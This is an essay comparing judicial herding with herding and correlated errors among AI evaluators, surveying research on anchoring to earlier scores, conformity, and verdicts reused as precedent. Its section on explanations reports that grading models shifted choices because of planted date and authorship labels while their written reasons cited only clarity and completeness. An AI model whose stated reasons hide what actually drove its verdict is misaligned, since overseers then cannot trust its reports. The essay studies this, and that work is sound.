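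If judges give more weight to an expert's ruling, they are doing what they should under the theory. But expertise can also predict agreement without influencing anyone. Suppose that later courts are right 70 percent of the time and never read the first court's opinion. They will agree with the first judge in 66 percent of cases if she is right 90 percent of the time, and in 58 percent if she is right 70 percent of the time. The expert gets more agreement because she and the later courts are more often right together. Prestige raises the same problem, and judges may also follow a famous colleague because they expect others to do so and want a uniform law, as Shadmehr and colleagues suggest. Taboni, who also draws on Klein's work, notes that some judges dislike creating a split and others do not mind.

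The Supreme Court's response to circuit splits is just as hard to interpret. Taboni cites a 2006 study by Stefanie Lindquist and Klein which found that the share of circuits on each side of a split correlates with the side the Court takes. That could mean that the majority of circuits is usually right, or that the justices count circuits, as the Court's majority did in *Tinklenberg*. Either way, a lower court that wants to avoid reversal has reason to join the larger side.

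### When precedents pile up

If earlier rulings gradually displace judges' own views, a judge's politics should matter less as precedent accumulates. In an influential analogy, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared judges to novelists who take turns writing chapters of one book, so that later writers have less freedom than earlier ones. Lindquist and Cross tested the idea by measuring how strongly circuit judges' ideology predicted their votes.

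The study began with 2,097 votes from four circuits between 1984 and 1988, and compared cases that an opinion described as being of first impression with randomly chosen others. It placed each judge on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, based mostly on lawyers' descriptions. The estimates imply that the odds of a conservative vote were about 1.6 times higher for a judge at the conservative end of the scale than for one at the liberal end in ordinary cases, and about three times higher in cases of first impression. The gap was even larger in civil rights cases, while in criminal cases ideology had no clear effect in either group.

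Precedent therefore restrains judges, but most of the restraint in this comparison probably comes from binding precedent, because the two groups differ in whether the judge's own court had already ruled. Other circuits may well have answered some of the "first impression" questions. The comparison shows that judges obey their own court, but it is little evidence of whether they follow their peers in other circuits.

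The other half of the study had a surprising result. It concerned section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting "under color of" state law. The Supreme Court read that phrase broadly in 1961, and a large number of cases followed. Lindquist and Cross analysed 939 votes in 350 cases, divided into three periods. If precedent increasingly constrained judges, ideology should have had less influence on their votes in the later periods.

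The effect of ideology on judges' votes did not fade over time. In 1961–1975, one study estimated, the odds of a conservative vote were about 1.9 times as high for the most conservative judges as for the most liberal. The ratio was 2.6 in 1976–1982, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and 5.7 in 1983–1990. The researchers suggest that a few clear precedents restrain judges, but that when there are a great many, a judge can usually find one that supports her side.

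The rise in the last period is only about 1.7 times its standard error, short of the 1.96 required by the usual two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The three judges on a panel also hear the same case and talk to one another, so the 939 votes probably carry less information than the calculation assumes. Lindquist and Cross note that the courts may have settled the easy questions first and left the hard, divisive ones for later. When they controlled for five common types of case, the increase remained but its statistical support weakened slightly. They also note that judges appointed by Presidents Carter and Reagan may have been further apart politically than their predecessors. The safer conclusion is that ideology did not lose its influence.

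They take comfort from this, because it suggests that precedent does not lock in bad decisions. Their example is suits against creditors, which defendants won regularly in the first two periods before plaintiffs started to do better. A broken cascade would look like this. But in 1982, just before the third period, the Supreme Court held in *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil*, a suit against a creditor, that a private party acting jointly with state officials could be liable under section 1983. The lower courts may have changed course because of that ruling.

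A cascade requires the same question to come up repeatedly, but precedents can also accumulate on questions that are only related. In Section 1983 cases, courts decided whether off-duty police officers, private schools, hospitals or lawyers had acted for the state, and an answer about schools does not settle the question about lawyers. The growing room for choice that Lindquist and Cross describe may therefore exist alongside herding on narrow questions, where courts have no conflicting precedents to choose from until one court departs from the earlier rulings.

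### Counting the Covid-19 rulings

Many narrow questions of this kind arose when businesses that had closed during the pandemic claimed on their property insurance. Courts across the country had to decide whether Covid-19 had caused physical damage to the premises. Thomas Moukawsher, a Connecticut trial judge, used these cases as his main example in the February 2023 Bloomberg Law column in which he complained of herd mentality.

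He wrote that a few early courts ruled for the insurers almost by reflex, without addressing the fact that courts often treat mould, asbestos or graffiti as physical damage even though nothing has collapsed. He names the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in *Gilreath Family & Cosmetic Dentistry v. Cincinnati Insurance* as one of these rulings. In his account, other courts then followed, citing the number of earlier decisions instead of the reasons for them. When a lone court disagreed, others dismissed it as an outlier without saying why it was wrong.

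If his description is accurate, these courts made the error in the ferry example, because they treated a count of rulings as a measure of evidence. The treatment of the lone court also hints at a reputational motive. But Moukawsher was arguing a case, names only two rulings and does not say how many of the others gave reasons of their own. A court that cites a majority may have studied the policy first and mentioned the count for reassurance. The insurers may also have had the better argument, and careful, independent judges would then have ruled much the same way. To call these rulings a cascade, we would need to know how many of the judges who ruled for an insurer had privately read the policy the other way.

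## Do AI evaluators herd?

A researcher can have the same AI model grade the same piece of work twice, once with earlier verdicts in its input and once without, and the first run has no effect on the second. The grade given without the verdicts serves as the model's private signal, and a consistent difference between the two grades measures the verdicts' influence. Taboni had to infer that influence from the order in which circuits ruled, because a judge who has read twenty rulings for insurers can't reread the policy as though she had read none.

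### How earlier verdicts reach an AI evaluator

A model that grades work sees the text someone sends it, which includes instructions, the work and perhaps a marking scheme. That text may also include earlier verdicts, often without anyone having decided that it should. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) describes systems in which one model writes a draft, an evaluator scores it, and the writer revises until the score is high enough. The record of the last round, such as "attempt 2, prior score 3.1", can be included with the new draft. A label from one stage of a process can reach the next stage in the same way, as can a verdict that a system stored and looked up later.

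Some designers include scores on purpose. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), researchers gave the evaluator a scored example from the same category as the response it was about to grade, to make its use of the scale more consistent. That score may make the evaluator stricter or more lenient, but it is for a different response, so it doesn't show what anyone thought of the one being graded.

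Models can also see each other's verdicts in a discussion, where several answer a question, read the other answers and revise their own. Or they may see a running tally of how many earlier evaluators approved an item, which is the closest equivalent to a lawyer's count of how many circuit courts have taken a position.

AI evaluators can also make the same mistake without any contact with each other, because they learned similar things in training. Hirshleifer and Teoh would call this clustering. To distinguish it from herding, an experiment has to compare evaluators who see earlier verdicts with evaluators who don't.

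### The Music Lab and its AI version

The largest such comparison copies an experiment on people. In Music Lab, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, participants could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs online and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided participants among nine separate groups, called worlds. In eight worlds participants saw how many times earlier participants there had downloaded each song, and in the ninth they saw no counts. Success was more unequal and less predictable in the eight worlds than in the ninth, and a song that happened to lead early could become a hit. Every world started with zero downloads, so the eight charts would have come out much alike if the songs' appeal alone had decided their success. Seeing the counts had a stronger effect in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads.

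Weak songs did not keep their lead indefinitely. Arnout van de Rijt later reanalysed the data and found that as choices accumulated, downloads more closely matched the songs' popularity in the world without download counts.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, replaced human listeners with AI agents. Each agent was a separate run of a model, given an invented listener's age, gender, country and favourite genres. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Each recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent began. Each of 13 models supplied all the agents for 17 separate worlds. One world had no counts and 1,440 agents. The other sixteen had 720 agents each. Eight of these showed counts beside randomly ordered titles (weak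 influence), and eight sorted the titles by count (strong influence). This makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all.

Hashemi and colleagues measured herding by how far the recommendations in a world with counts diverged from those in the world without them. If p is a song's share of recommendations with counts and q its share without, the divergence is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all songs, which is zero when the shares match. For example, if two songs split the recommendations evenly without counts and 90–10 with them, the divergence is 0.37.

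The models' average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. The ratio is smaller under strong influence because people herded much more when the list was sorted by popularity. OpenAI's GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as far. Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The eight models that answer directly diverged 2.4 times as far as those five under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence.

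The first few agents strongly influenced which songs became popular. Hashemi and colleagues measured how closely a song's popularity correlated with its independent appeal and with its share of the recommendations made by the first 30 agents in the same world.

| Population | Independent appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Independent appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
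|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Eight other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The first 30 agents' choices predicted those of the remaining 690 better than independent appeal did for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence (all but GPT-5) and for all 13 under strong influence. With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the early choices predicted the later ones almost perfectly (0.998), while independent appeal predicted very little (0.118). Among people, early choices mattered more than appeal only when the list was sorted by popularity.

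In 15 of Music Lab's 16 worlds that showed download counts, people's downloads also matched independent appeal better in the second half than in the first. Among the AI agents, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues note that the agents' choices might still have corrected themselves over a longer sequence.

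More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between divergence and a composite benchmark score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The weak-influence correlation fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. With only 13 models, it is hard to separate general capability from reasoning, since the reasoning models averaged 32 on the index and the others averaged 11. The more capable models also did not reliably correct their own cascades.

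### What songs can and can't show about grading

There is no correct choice of song. A song's popularity among agents who see no counts shows only what one model's agents prefer when left alone, so a divergence from it is a loss of independence but not necessarily an error. An evaluator that follows earlier verdicts on a mathematical proof might become more accurate, as Castillo did when she followed Abbott and Brandt.

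The agents also had to choose what to read, and a title reveals little about a lyric. When the private signal is that weak, a count is useful information, and following it is rational under the 1992 theory. A song that nobody opened could never gain a recommendation, however good it was. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents open twelve songs instead of four, divergence and unpredictability fell, though the main patterns remained. An evaluator with a single essay to grade doesn't have to choose what to read, so the Music Lab design probably overstates how much it would herd. The problem does arise when a system asks a model to shortlist job applications before reading any in full.

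The comparison with people is rough, and Hashemi and colleagues call the human figures a qualitative benchmark. People listened to recordings, while the agents read lyrics. People also chose how many songs to try, and under weak influence they saw a grid, not a list. But even with no counts, people strongly preferred songs near the top of the list, while most of the models hardly did. Under strong influence, people may therefore have been responding partly to position, which would make the gap between people and models larger than it looks.

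Finally, each population consisted of copies of one model, and none of the 13 models was released since mid-2026. Mixed populations could behave differently, and the trend with capability suggests newer models might herd less on a task this simple. Hashemi and colleagues warn that harder tasks, or agents that can argue with and pressure each other, might reverse that trend.

### Tasks with a right answer

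*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) adapts the laboratory urn experiment for nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In the medical version, a patient has either appendicitis or diverticulitis, with equal probability. The model learns one symptom, which points to the right disease two times in three, and the diagnoses of one to three colleagues, each equally accurate. The evidence is right 55 percent of the time in a legal version and 70 percent of the time in an investment version.

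The researchers used the models' stated confidence to estimate how much weight the models gave each piece of evidence. A Bayesian would give each a weight of 1. They also recorded what the models did when the evidence balanced exactly, as it does for Brandt when her signal opposes Abbott's ruling.

| Scenario | Accuracy of each piece of evidence | Weight on own signal | Weight on each colleague's decision | Followed own signal when evidence balanced |
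|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

In the legal scenario, a colleague's decision counted almost twice as much as the model's own signal. Evaluators who consistently applied those weights in sequence would all copy the first verdict, because a single contrary decision would outweigh their own signals. They would be right 55 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the ferry judges with equally weak signals. In the other two scenarios, the models gave too little weight to everything. That does not delay a cascade, because its start depends on the relative weights. A single contrary decision would still narrowly outweigh the model's own signal with the medical weights, but it would take two with the investment weights, as it does for the ferry judges. Students in the experiment by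 Goeree and colleagues followed their own draw in 85 percent of balanced cases, far more often than the models did in any scenario.

The researchers interpret the legal result as a sign that models rely on the group when evidence is weak, in a way that resembles social pressure. But the three scenarios differ in wording as well as in the accuracy of the evidence, so the design allows simpler explanations. Confidence is also an imprecise measure near 50 percent. A model that answers "60 percent" when the correct figure is 55 appears to give the evidence twice its proper weight, although it may only have chosen a round number.

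The more important gap is that no model in the experiment was part of a real sequence of evaluators. The researchers wrote the colleagues' decisions and described each colleague as equally accurate when deciding alone, so giving all three decisions full weight was correct. Judge Dunn has the harder task of working out that Castillo's ruling adds no information to the first two. A model that treats every earlier verdict as an independent opinion would pass this test and still be misled by a cascade.

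Other researchers have tested longer sequences of agents and larger majorities, and Hashemi and colleagues survey their results. In a 2025 experiment by Zhong and colleagues, 100 agents rated a film in turn, each seeing the average of the earlier ratings, and the ratings stayed close to that average. Weng and colleagues (2025) showed eleven models the answers of several peers before asking the models for their own. All eleven conformed to some extent, but the larger models conformed less. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that models conformed more when the unanimous group was larger or sounded more confident, and when they were less certain of their first answer. Cascade theory would predict this last result, since a weak private signal is easier to outweigh.

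Qu and colleagues (2026) found that when models conformed, wrong peers caused more harmful revisions than right peers caused helpful ones. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested ways to make 23 models less suggestible and found that models that were better at resisting wrong peers generally learned less from right ones. Reasoning improved both abilities on questions that a model could work out, but the trade-off remained on two other tests.

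Discussion among models has similarly mixed results. Du and colleagues (2024) found that models gave more factual answers after debating each other, while Wynn and colleagues (2025) found that debate sometimes lowered accuracy because models abandoned correct answers. In a misinformation task with seven agents, Han and colleagues (2026) found that agents with more connections to each other agreed sooner but were more likely to settle confidently on a wrong answer, much as Banerjee's diners do.

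### Evaluators that see an earlier score

The experiment closest to actual grading is by Kapetanovic and colleagues. They had eight models score 20 fixed texts, including summaries, stories, factual answers and code reviews, from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. They presented each text in three ways: with no history, with a note that it was a revision, and with that note plus an attempt number and a previous score. They drew the previous score at random from below the pass mark and did not tell the models that it was random.

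With the full history attached, average scores fell clearly for seven of the eight models. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 with GPT-4.1. Scores for code reviews hardly moved, while those for the other three kinds of text fell by about 0.3 points on average. Evaluators may be more certain of their own judgments when work is easier to check, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

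An evaluator can reasonably lower its score after learning that a text failed last time, just as Castillo has reason to trust two earlier courts. The researchers object that systems treat the second score as a separate opinion when it partly repeats the first. The models also seem not to have weighed the old score as a Bayesian would. On one story, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.0 with no history, 4.8 with only the revision note and about 4.4 with a previous score, and it made little difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. In a separate test on a summary, the value of the old score did matter.

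The version with the old score also added an attempt number, so it is unclear how much of the drop the score alone caused. Every planted score was a failing one, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would have led the evaluators to score higher.

Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested a real task, in which a company sorts messaging campaigns into three classes according to whether they comply with its rules. They asked GPT-4.1 to relabel 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6 percent of them when it wasn't shown the old label and 11.3 percent when it was. In a second test, on 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, attaching a wrong label to each lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent.

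In the first test, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label as the earlier model 65.8 percent of the time without seeing that model's label, and 81.5 percent of the time with the label attached. The influence of the earlier label therefore accounts for about 16 of the 81.5 points.

These eight evaluators and the nine models in the urn-style task all date from 2025 or earlier. Results from them, and from the 13 models in the song experiment, are not direct evidence about models released since mid-2026.

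### Explanations that leave out the influence

Talley expected written opinions to protect courts from cascades. AI evaluators can easily write reasons too. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether they mention in those reasons what shifted their verdicts.

In one study, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, choosing the better text in each pair and explaining why. The researchers then added false labels that dated one text 2025 and the other 1950, and swapped the dates in a second run. On the everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when it had the recent date and 42 percent when it had the old one. Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted by 16 points. Authorship labels also affected GPT-4o, which chose the first answer 62 percent of the time when it was credited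 to an expert and the other answer's source was labeled unknown, and 44 percent when the labels were swapped.

None of the explanations mentioned a label. The evaluators justified their choices by citing qualities such as clarity and completeness, which the labels had not changed.

These labels were not earlier verdicts, and some of the other shifts were only three to seven points on 100 pairs, which could be chance. The prompt also asked for a brief reason with correctness and clarity in mind, so a model had little reason to mention a date. Still, the finding gives us less reason to expect that an AI evaluator's written reasons will show when it has followed someone else. When judges follow earlier verdicts without voicing their doubts, ten opinions provide no more evidence than two, and the same would be true of evaluators that follow others without mentioning it.

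A model's reasoning before it answers may reveal more than its final explanation. Hashemi and colleagues examined this reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 and found explicit references to the songs' popularity in every log. However, the popularity counts were a prominent part of that task, while the labels in the Silent Judge experiment were one-line additions.

### Errors that evaluators share without contact

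A panel of evaluators that never see each other's verdicts can't herd, but it may still have much less evidence to offer than its size suggests. The standard measure is the effective number of votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of evaluators, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors across all pairs. For each item, an evaluator's error is coded as one if it was wrong and zero if it was right, so ρ is high when evaluators tend to be wrong on the same items.

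The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each evaluator's errors have variance v, the average of n independent evaluators has variance v/n. If each pair of evaluators' errors has correlation ρ, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number is the size of an independent panel with the same variance. It equals n when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. For any ρ in between, it stays below 1/ρ, however many evaluators join.

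*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this measure to nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In the main test, the models read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. Kohli also used two similar data sets and RewardBench, in which the evaluator picks the better of two responses. Each of the four tests had 1,000 items.

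| Test | Average correlation of errors | Effective number of votes, out of nine | Majority of nine is right | Best single evaluator is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better response | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

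The correlation was highest, at 0.482, for sentence pairs in the main set whose two sentences contradict each other. At that correlation, nine evaluators provide as much evidence as 1.85 independent ones. On the main set as a whole, the ceiling of 1/ρ is about 2.6 independent votes, however many similar models are added.

The best single evaluator did better than the majority on three of the four tests, but that comparison slightly favors the single evaluator, since nobody can identify the best one without already knowing the right answers. In a more informative comparison, Kohli simulated a panel in which each model kept its typical errors, adjusted for how hard each item was, but made them independently. The simulated panel was right on about 94 percent of the main set, 22 percentage points above the real one.

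Agreement within the panel was also weaker evidence than it appeared. All nine evaluators gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 main items, and 9.1 percent of those answers were wrong. If the evaluators' errors had been independent, Kohli would have expected about 0.02 percent to be wrong. Unanimity among ten circuit courts is also weaker evidence than it appears, though there the cause is that later courts read the earlier courts' decisions.

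Using models from different companies did not prevent correlated errors. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from two companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456.

These sentence pairs may be ambiguous, and the nine models may share a defensible reading that most of the human labellers rejected. Kohli tested this by looking only at the 179 items on which at least 80 percent of the people agreed. The effective number rose to 2.67, still far below nine. He also estimates that panels of people are worth four to six votes on the same tests, but he simulated those panels by drawing answers at random from the pooled human labels, which leaves out any tendency of particular people to err together. The gap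 between people and models may therefore be smaller than it seems. Kohli calls the pattern herding, but his evaluators had no contact, so their errors were correlated without herding.

The effective number of evaluators measures noise and doesn't translate directly into accuracy. For example, two independent evaluators can tie, but nine correlated ones choosing between two options can't.

### Newer models, similar mistakes

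The newest models in Kohli's panel are from 2025. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three released since mid-2026 (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). They compared these with Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers and gives a probability for each without writing any text. They expected Jev's different design to lead to different mistakes. Each evaluator judged the same 5,003 items, such as whether an essay met a certain criterion, without access to the others' verdicts.

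Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident from each of seven sets of graded criteria, 84 in all. The three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0 percent). If the errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been 50.3 percent, based on how often each model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct label. Higher-priced models from the same three companies matched Jev's wrong answers 94.8 percent of the time. The three language models also matched 86.5 percent of the confident errors made by Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's kind, compared with an expected 47.9 percent.

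Some of these errors may come from unreliable labels. Jev made 72 confident errors on items that several people had graded, and 62 of them were on items where the graders disagreed. When graders are split, a model that picks the minority answer hasn't clearly made a mistake, and other models may pick the same answer for good reasons. This is a weaker explanation for repeated errors on items where all the graders agreed, but only ten of the 72 errors were on such items.

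More capable models seem to herd less but share more errors. They herded less in the song experiment. But Rao and Callison-Burch's review describes two 2025 studies that link capability to shared error. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that larger, more accurate ones make highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes grow more alike as capability rises. If both trends continue, shared error will become a larger problem than herding for AI panels.

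### Why hiding verdicts is only a partial cure

Hiding earlier verdicts makes each evaluator report its own reading. This is enough in the ferry example, because the judges' signals are independent and only copying destroys information. When signals are correlated, evaluators agree more often than independent ones would, even if they can't see each other's verdicts.

Suppose nine evaluators are each right 70 percent of the time. On 39.1 percent of items they all share one reading, so they are all right or all wrong, and on the rest each reads the item independently. The correlation between their errors is then 0.391, the same as in Kohli's main test. The table compares two ways of reaching a verdict. In the first, the evaluators judge in sequence, each sees every earlier verdict and follows the same rules as the ferry judges, and the ninth evaluator's verdict is used. In the second, no evaluator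 sees another's verdict, and the majority decides.

| | Ninth evaluator, verdicts visible | Majority of nine, verdicts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 84.0% | 90.1% |
| Errors with a correlation of 0.391 | 78.5% | 82.3% |

Hiding the verdicts helps in both rows, by about six points in the first and four in the second. But the correlated panel with hidden verdicts does worse than the independent panel whose members copy each other. Adding more evaluators with hidden verdicts would not close the gap, because they are all wrong on 30 percent of the items where they share a reading. Even an unlimited number would get 11.7 percent of all items wrong. Real panels may gain even less from majority voting. The members of Kohli's panel averaged 67.5 percent on the main set and their majority reached 72.0 percent, a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 12 in this example.

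The company's messaging campaigns show the same limit with real verdicts. Removing the old classifier's wrong label reduced the share of errors that GPT-4.1 repeated from 81.5 to 65.8 percent. GPT-4.1 never saw the old label in that condition, so hiding it could not prevent the remaining repeated errors.

The six circuits that upheld the Coal Act also had common sources, but judges know which precedents their colleagues have read. The common sources behind AI models are harder to trace. Perplexity's Decider was trained on 626,033 examples, and Rao and Callison-Burch report that its published code labels artificial examples with GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model from the same family as GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna and the Decider may therefore make some of the same mistakes even if neither receives the other's verdicts. The developers of Jev and of the three language models have not disclosed their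 training data.

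## What happens when AI verdicts are stored and reused as precedent?

An AI verdict acts as a precedent when a system gives it to later evaluators as an example, a rule or a training label. Hiding one evaluator's verdict from the next does little good if the system later reuses it in one of these ways. The verdict may even be binding if the system's designer tells later evaluators to follow it.

### What each kind of reuse keeps

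Suppose a ferry company uses an AI evaluator to decide refund claims and saves the facts and decision of each claim, and perhaps the reasons, in a database. When a new claim arrives, the system adds the most similar old ones to the evaluator's input. Nobody can tell from a saved entry whether the evaluator judged the claim on its own facts or copied the examples it saw, unless the designer adds a record of this. If it copied them, the database gains another decision but no new evidence, as the law did when Castillo followed Abbott and Brandt.

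The company could also have a model condense past decisions into guidance, such as "treat a boat more than six hours late as cancelled". In *CyberJurors* (2026), which deals with e-commerce disputes, a model reads the votes and reasons of 17 human jurors and writes a guideline that later AI verdicts draw on. A guideline can leave out the unusual facts of the original dispute, and it may read the same whether the jurors split nine to eight or agreed unanimously. *VERDICT* (2026), a system for predicting court judgments, also turns precedents into short directives, but it stores a confidence score and the supporting cases with each one.

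*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews evaluators that gather evidence before they decide. The survey warns of "upstream lock-in", in which a flawed rubric constrains every judgment made with it. It also finds that most of these evaluators keep notes only on the current case, and few carry experience over to later ones.

Finally, the company could train a new evaluator on the old one's decisions. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, describes this as moving experience into a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The training examples may include reasons, but after training there is no entry to look up or delete. The new evaluator isn't given the earlier verdicts when it decides, so its agreement with the old one looks independent. The GPT-5.6 Sol labels in the training code for Perplexity's Decider raise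 this problem.

### One thousand passengers

Suppose 1,000 passengers file claims that are alike in every way that matters, and the evaluator is right 70 percent of the time. If it judges each claim afresh and its errors are independent, it will get about 300 wrong, usually between 270 and 330. If the company instead stores the first verdict and follows it, the expected number of errors is still 300, but there is a 70 percent chance that all 1,000 decisions are right and a 30 percent chance that all are wrong.

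An auditor checking for consistency will find that two fresh verdicts picked at random disagree 42 percent of the time, which shows that something is wrong. The same check will never find a disagreement when the stored verdict is reused, even if every passenger has received the wrong answer. Checking one claim against a reliable outside answer would expose that error and settle the other 999 claims too.

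The company can improve the stored verdict by judging the first claim five times and storing the majority answer. If the five judgments are independent, the chance that the whole line is wrong falls to 16.3 percent, and the expected number of errors falls to 163. That is far fewer errors than 1,000 fresh verdicts would produce, and it takes only five evaluations.

Five runs of one model are unlikely to be fully independent. If their errors had the correlation of 0.391 that Kohli found between different models, and that correlation came from a shared reading, as in the nine-evaluator example, the chance that every verdict in the line is wrong would be 21.7 percent. But if the evaluator misreads the refund rule the same way every time, 1,000 fresh verdicts would all be wrong too, so storing the first one does no extra harm.

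### How strongly a recorded decision moves a model

The example assumes that the evaluator always follows the stored verdict. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested how much precedent influences a language model by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that 31 US federal judges had already taken. The task is a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Its four versions vary whether the defendant is sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fits precedent.

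Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. Students who had taken part in the same experiment responded the same way, but judges were swayed by sympathy and not by precedent. Posner and Saran, who call GPT-4o a formalist, tried and failed to prompt it to decide more like the judges. The comparison with judges is based on a small sample, about eight per version. The design also cannot show why GPT-4o followed precedent. It may have treated the precedent as an authority to obey or as evidence of the right answer, and only the second could produce a cascade.

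Models had less reason to defer to recorded decisions in an experiment by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. The researchers told models to decide refund and similar requests by applying written rules, and also showed them three past cases. They chose 65 close calls, requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in some of four tries and denied in others. The past cases were copies of the request with a few details changed, so that the facts supported approval in one set and denial in the other. The researchers then switched the recorded decisions.

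In one request, a customer wants a refund for a game after an update removed its advertised co-operative mode. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six tries when the three past cases were marked as denied, and in all six when the same cases were marked as approved. The table shows its approval rate across all 65 requests. Without any past cases, it approved 55.1 percent of the time.

| Recorded decision on the three past cases | Their facts support approval | Their facts support denial |
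|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised approvals by 41.7 points on average. The effect was 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna on the same requests and about 31 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 on a separate set of invented policies.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With no decisions shown, cases that deserved approval made DeepSeek less likely to approve the new request, perhaps because it looked weak beside them. Three people judged 40 of the requests, and the effect was about as large on those they would approve as on those they would deny, so DeepSeek was not simply moving towards the right answer. Even correctly decided precedents can therefore mislead. In the two conditions where the recorded decisions matched the facts, approvals fell to 44.1 and 28.7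 percent, both below the rate without precedents.

When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of recorded decisions fell from 42.7 to 9.0 points, which the researchers could not clearly distinguish from zero. The effect was also small, about 4 points, on requests that were not close calls. Stored verdicts therefore matter most when a hard question keeps returning in nearly the same form, as it does for the 1,000 passengers.

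An average effect of about 42 points could mean that recorded decisions settle two in five close calls outright and don't affect the rest. The first stored verdict on each of those calls would then last indefinitely. It could also mean that recorded decisions shift the chance of approval by 42 points in every close call. In that case, if every new verdict enters the store and the chance of approval rises in proportion to the share of approvals already there, starting with an approval instead of a denial would raise the expected share of approvals after 1,000 cases by only about 2 points. Yao and colleagues did not test which possibility is closer to the truth. They prepared the past cases in advance, and they note that retrieval from a live stream of requests remains to be studied.

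### Proposals to oversee AI with cases

Researchers first proposed stored cases as a way to guide AI where written rules are too vague. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe how to build such a collection, using requests for legal advice as an example. They gathered 33 starting questions, many from a Reddit forum, and asked 20 legal experts which facts mattered, such as whether minors were involved. GPT-4 then wrote variations on the questions. Under the proposal, members of the public would rate how appropriate and how harmful different kinds of answer were, and each case would be stored with their judgments. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that such an approach is appealing because people may agree about particular cases even where they could not agree on general principles.

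*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested a way of reusing past decisions as precedent. People and language models judged which comments three Reddit communities should remove and how toxic two groups of people would find social media posts. For each new case, the system retrieved up to 15 similar past ones. A person or a language model marked the true precedents, and the system derived the answer from the recorded decisions on those. Language models matched the group's own decisions more often with this method than with written guidelines, by 21 to 33 percentage points in four of the five groups. People gained 16 to 23 points in four of the five.

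The method worked for people only when the precedents were binding. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, participants who saw the same past cases but gave their own final answer did no better than those with written guidelines. Binding people to past decisions makes sense if those decisions are right, and Chen and Zhang treat them as a "reliable source of truth". But they drew the stored cases and the test cases from the same body of group decisions, so their accuracy score measures consistency with the group. A system that reproduced the moderators' habitual mistakes would score well. Consistency with the group may be all that accuracy can mean for a question of community taste, but it would not be enough for a disputed refund rule.

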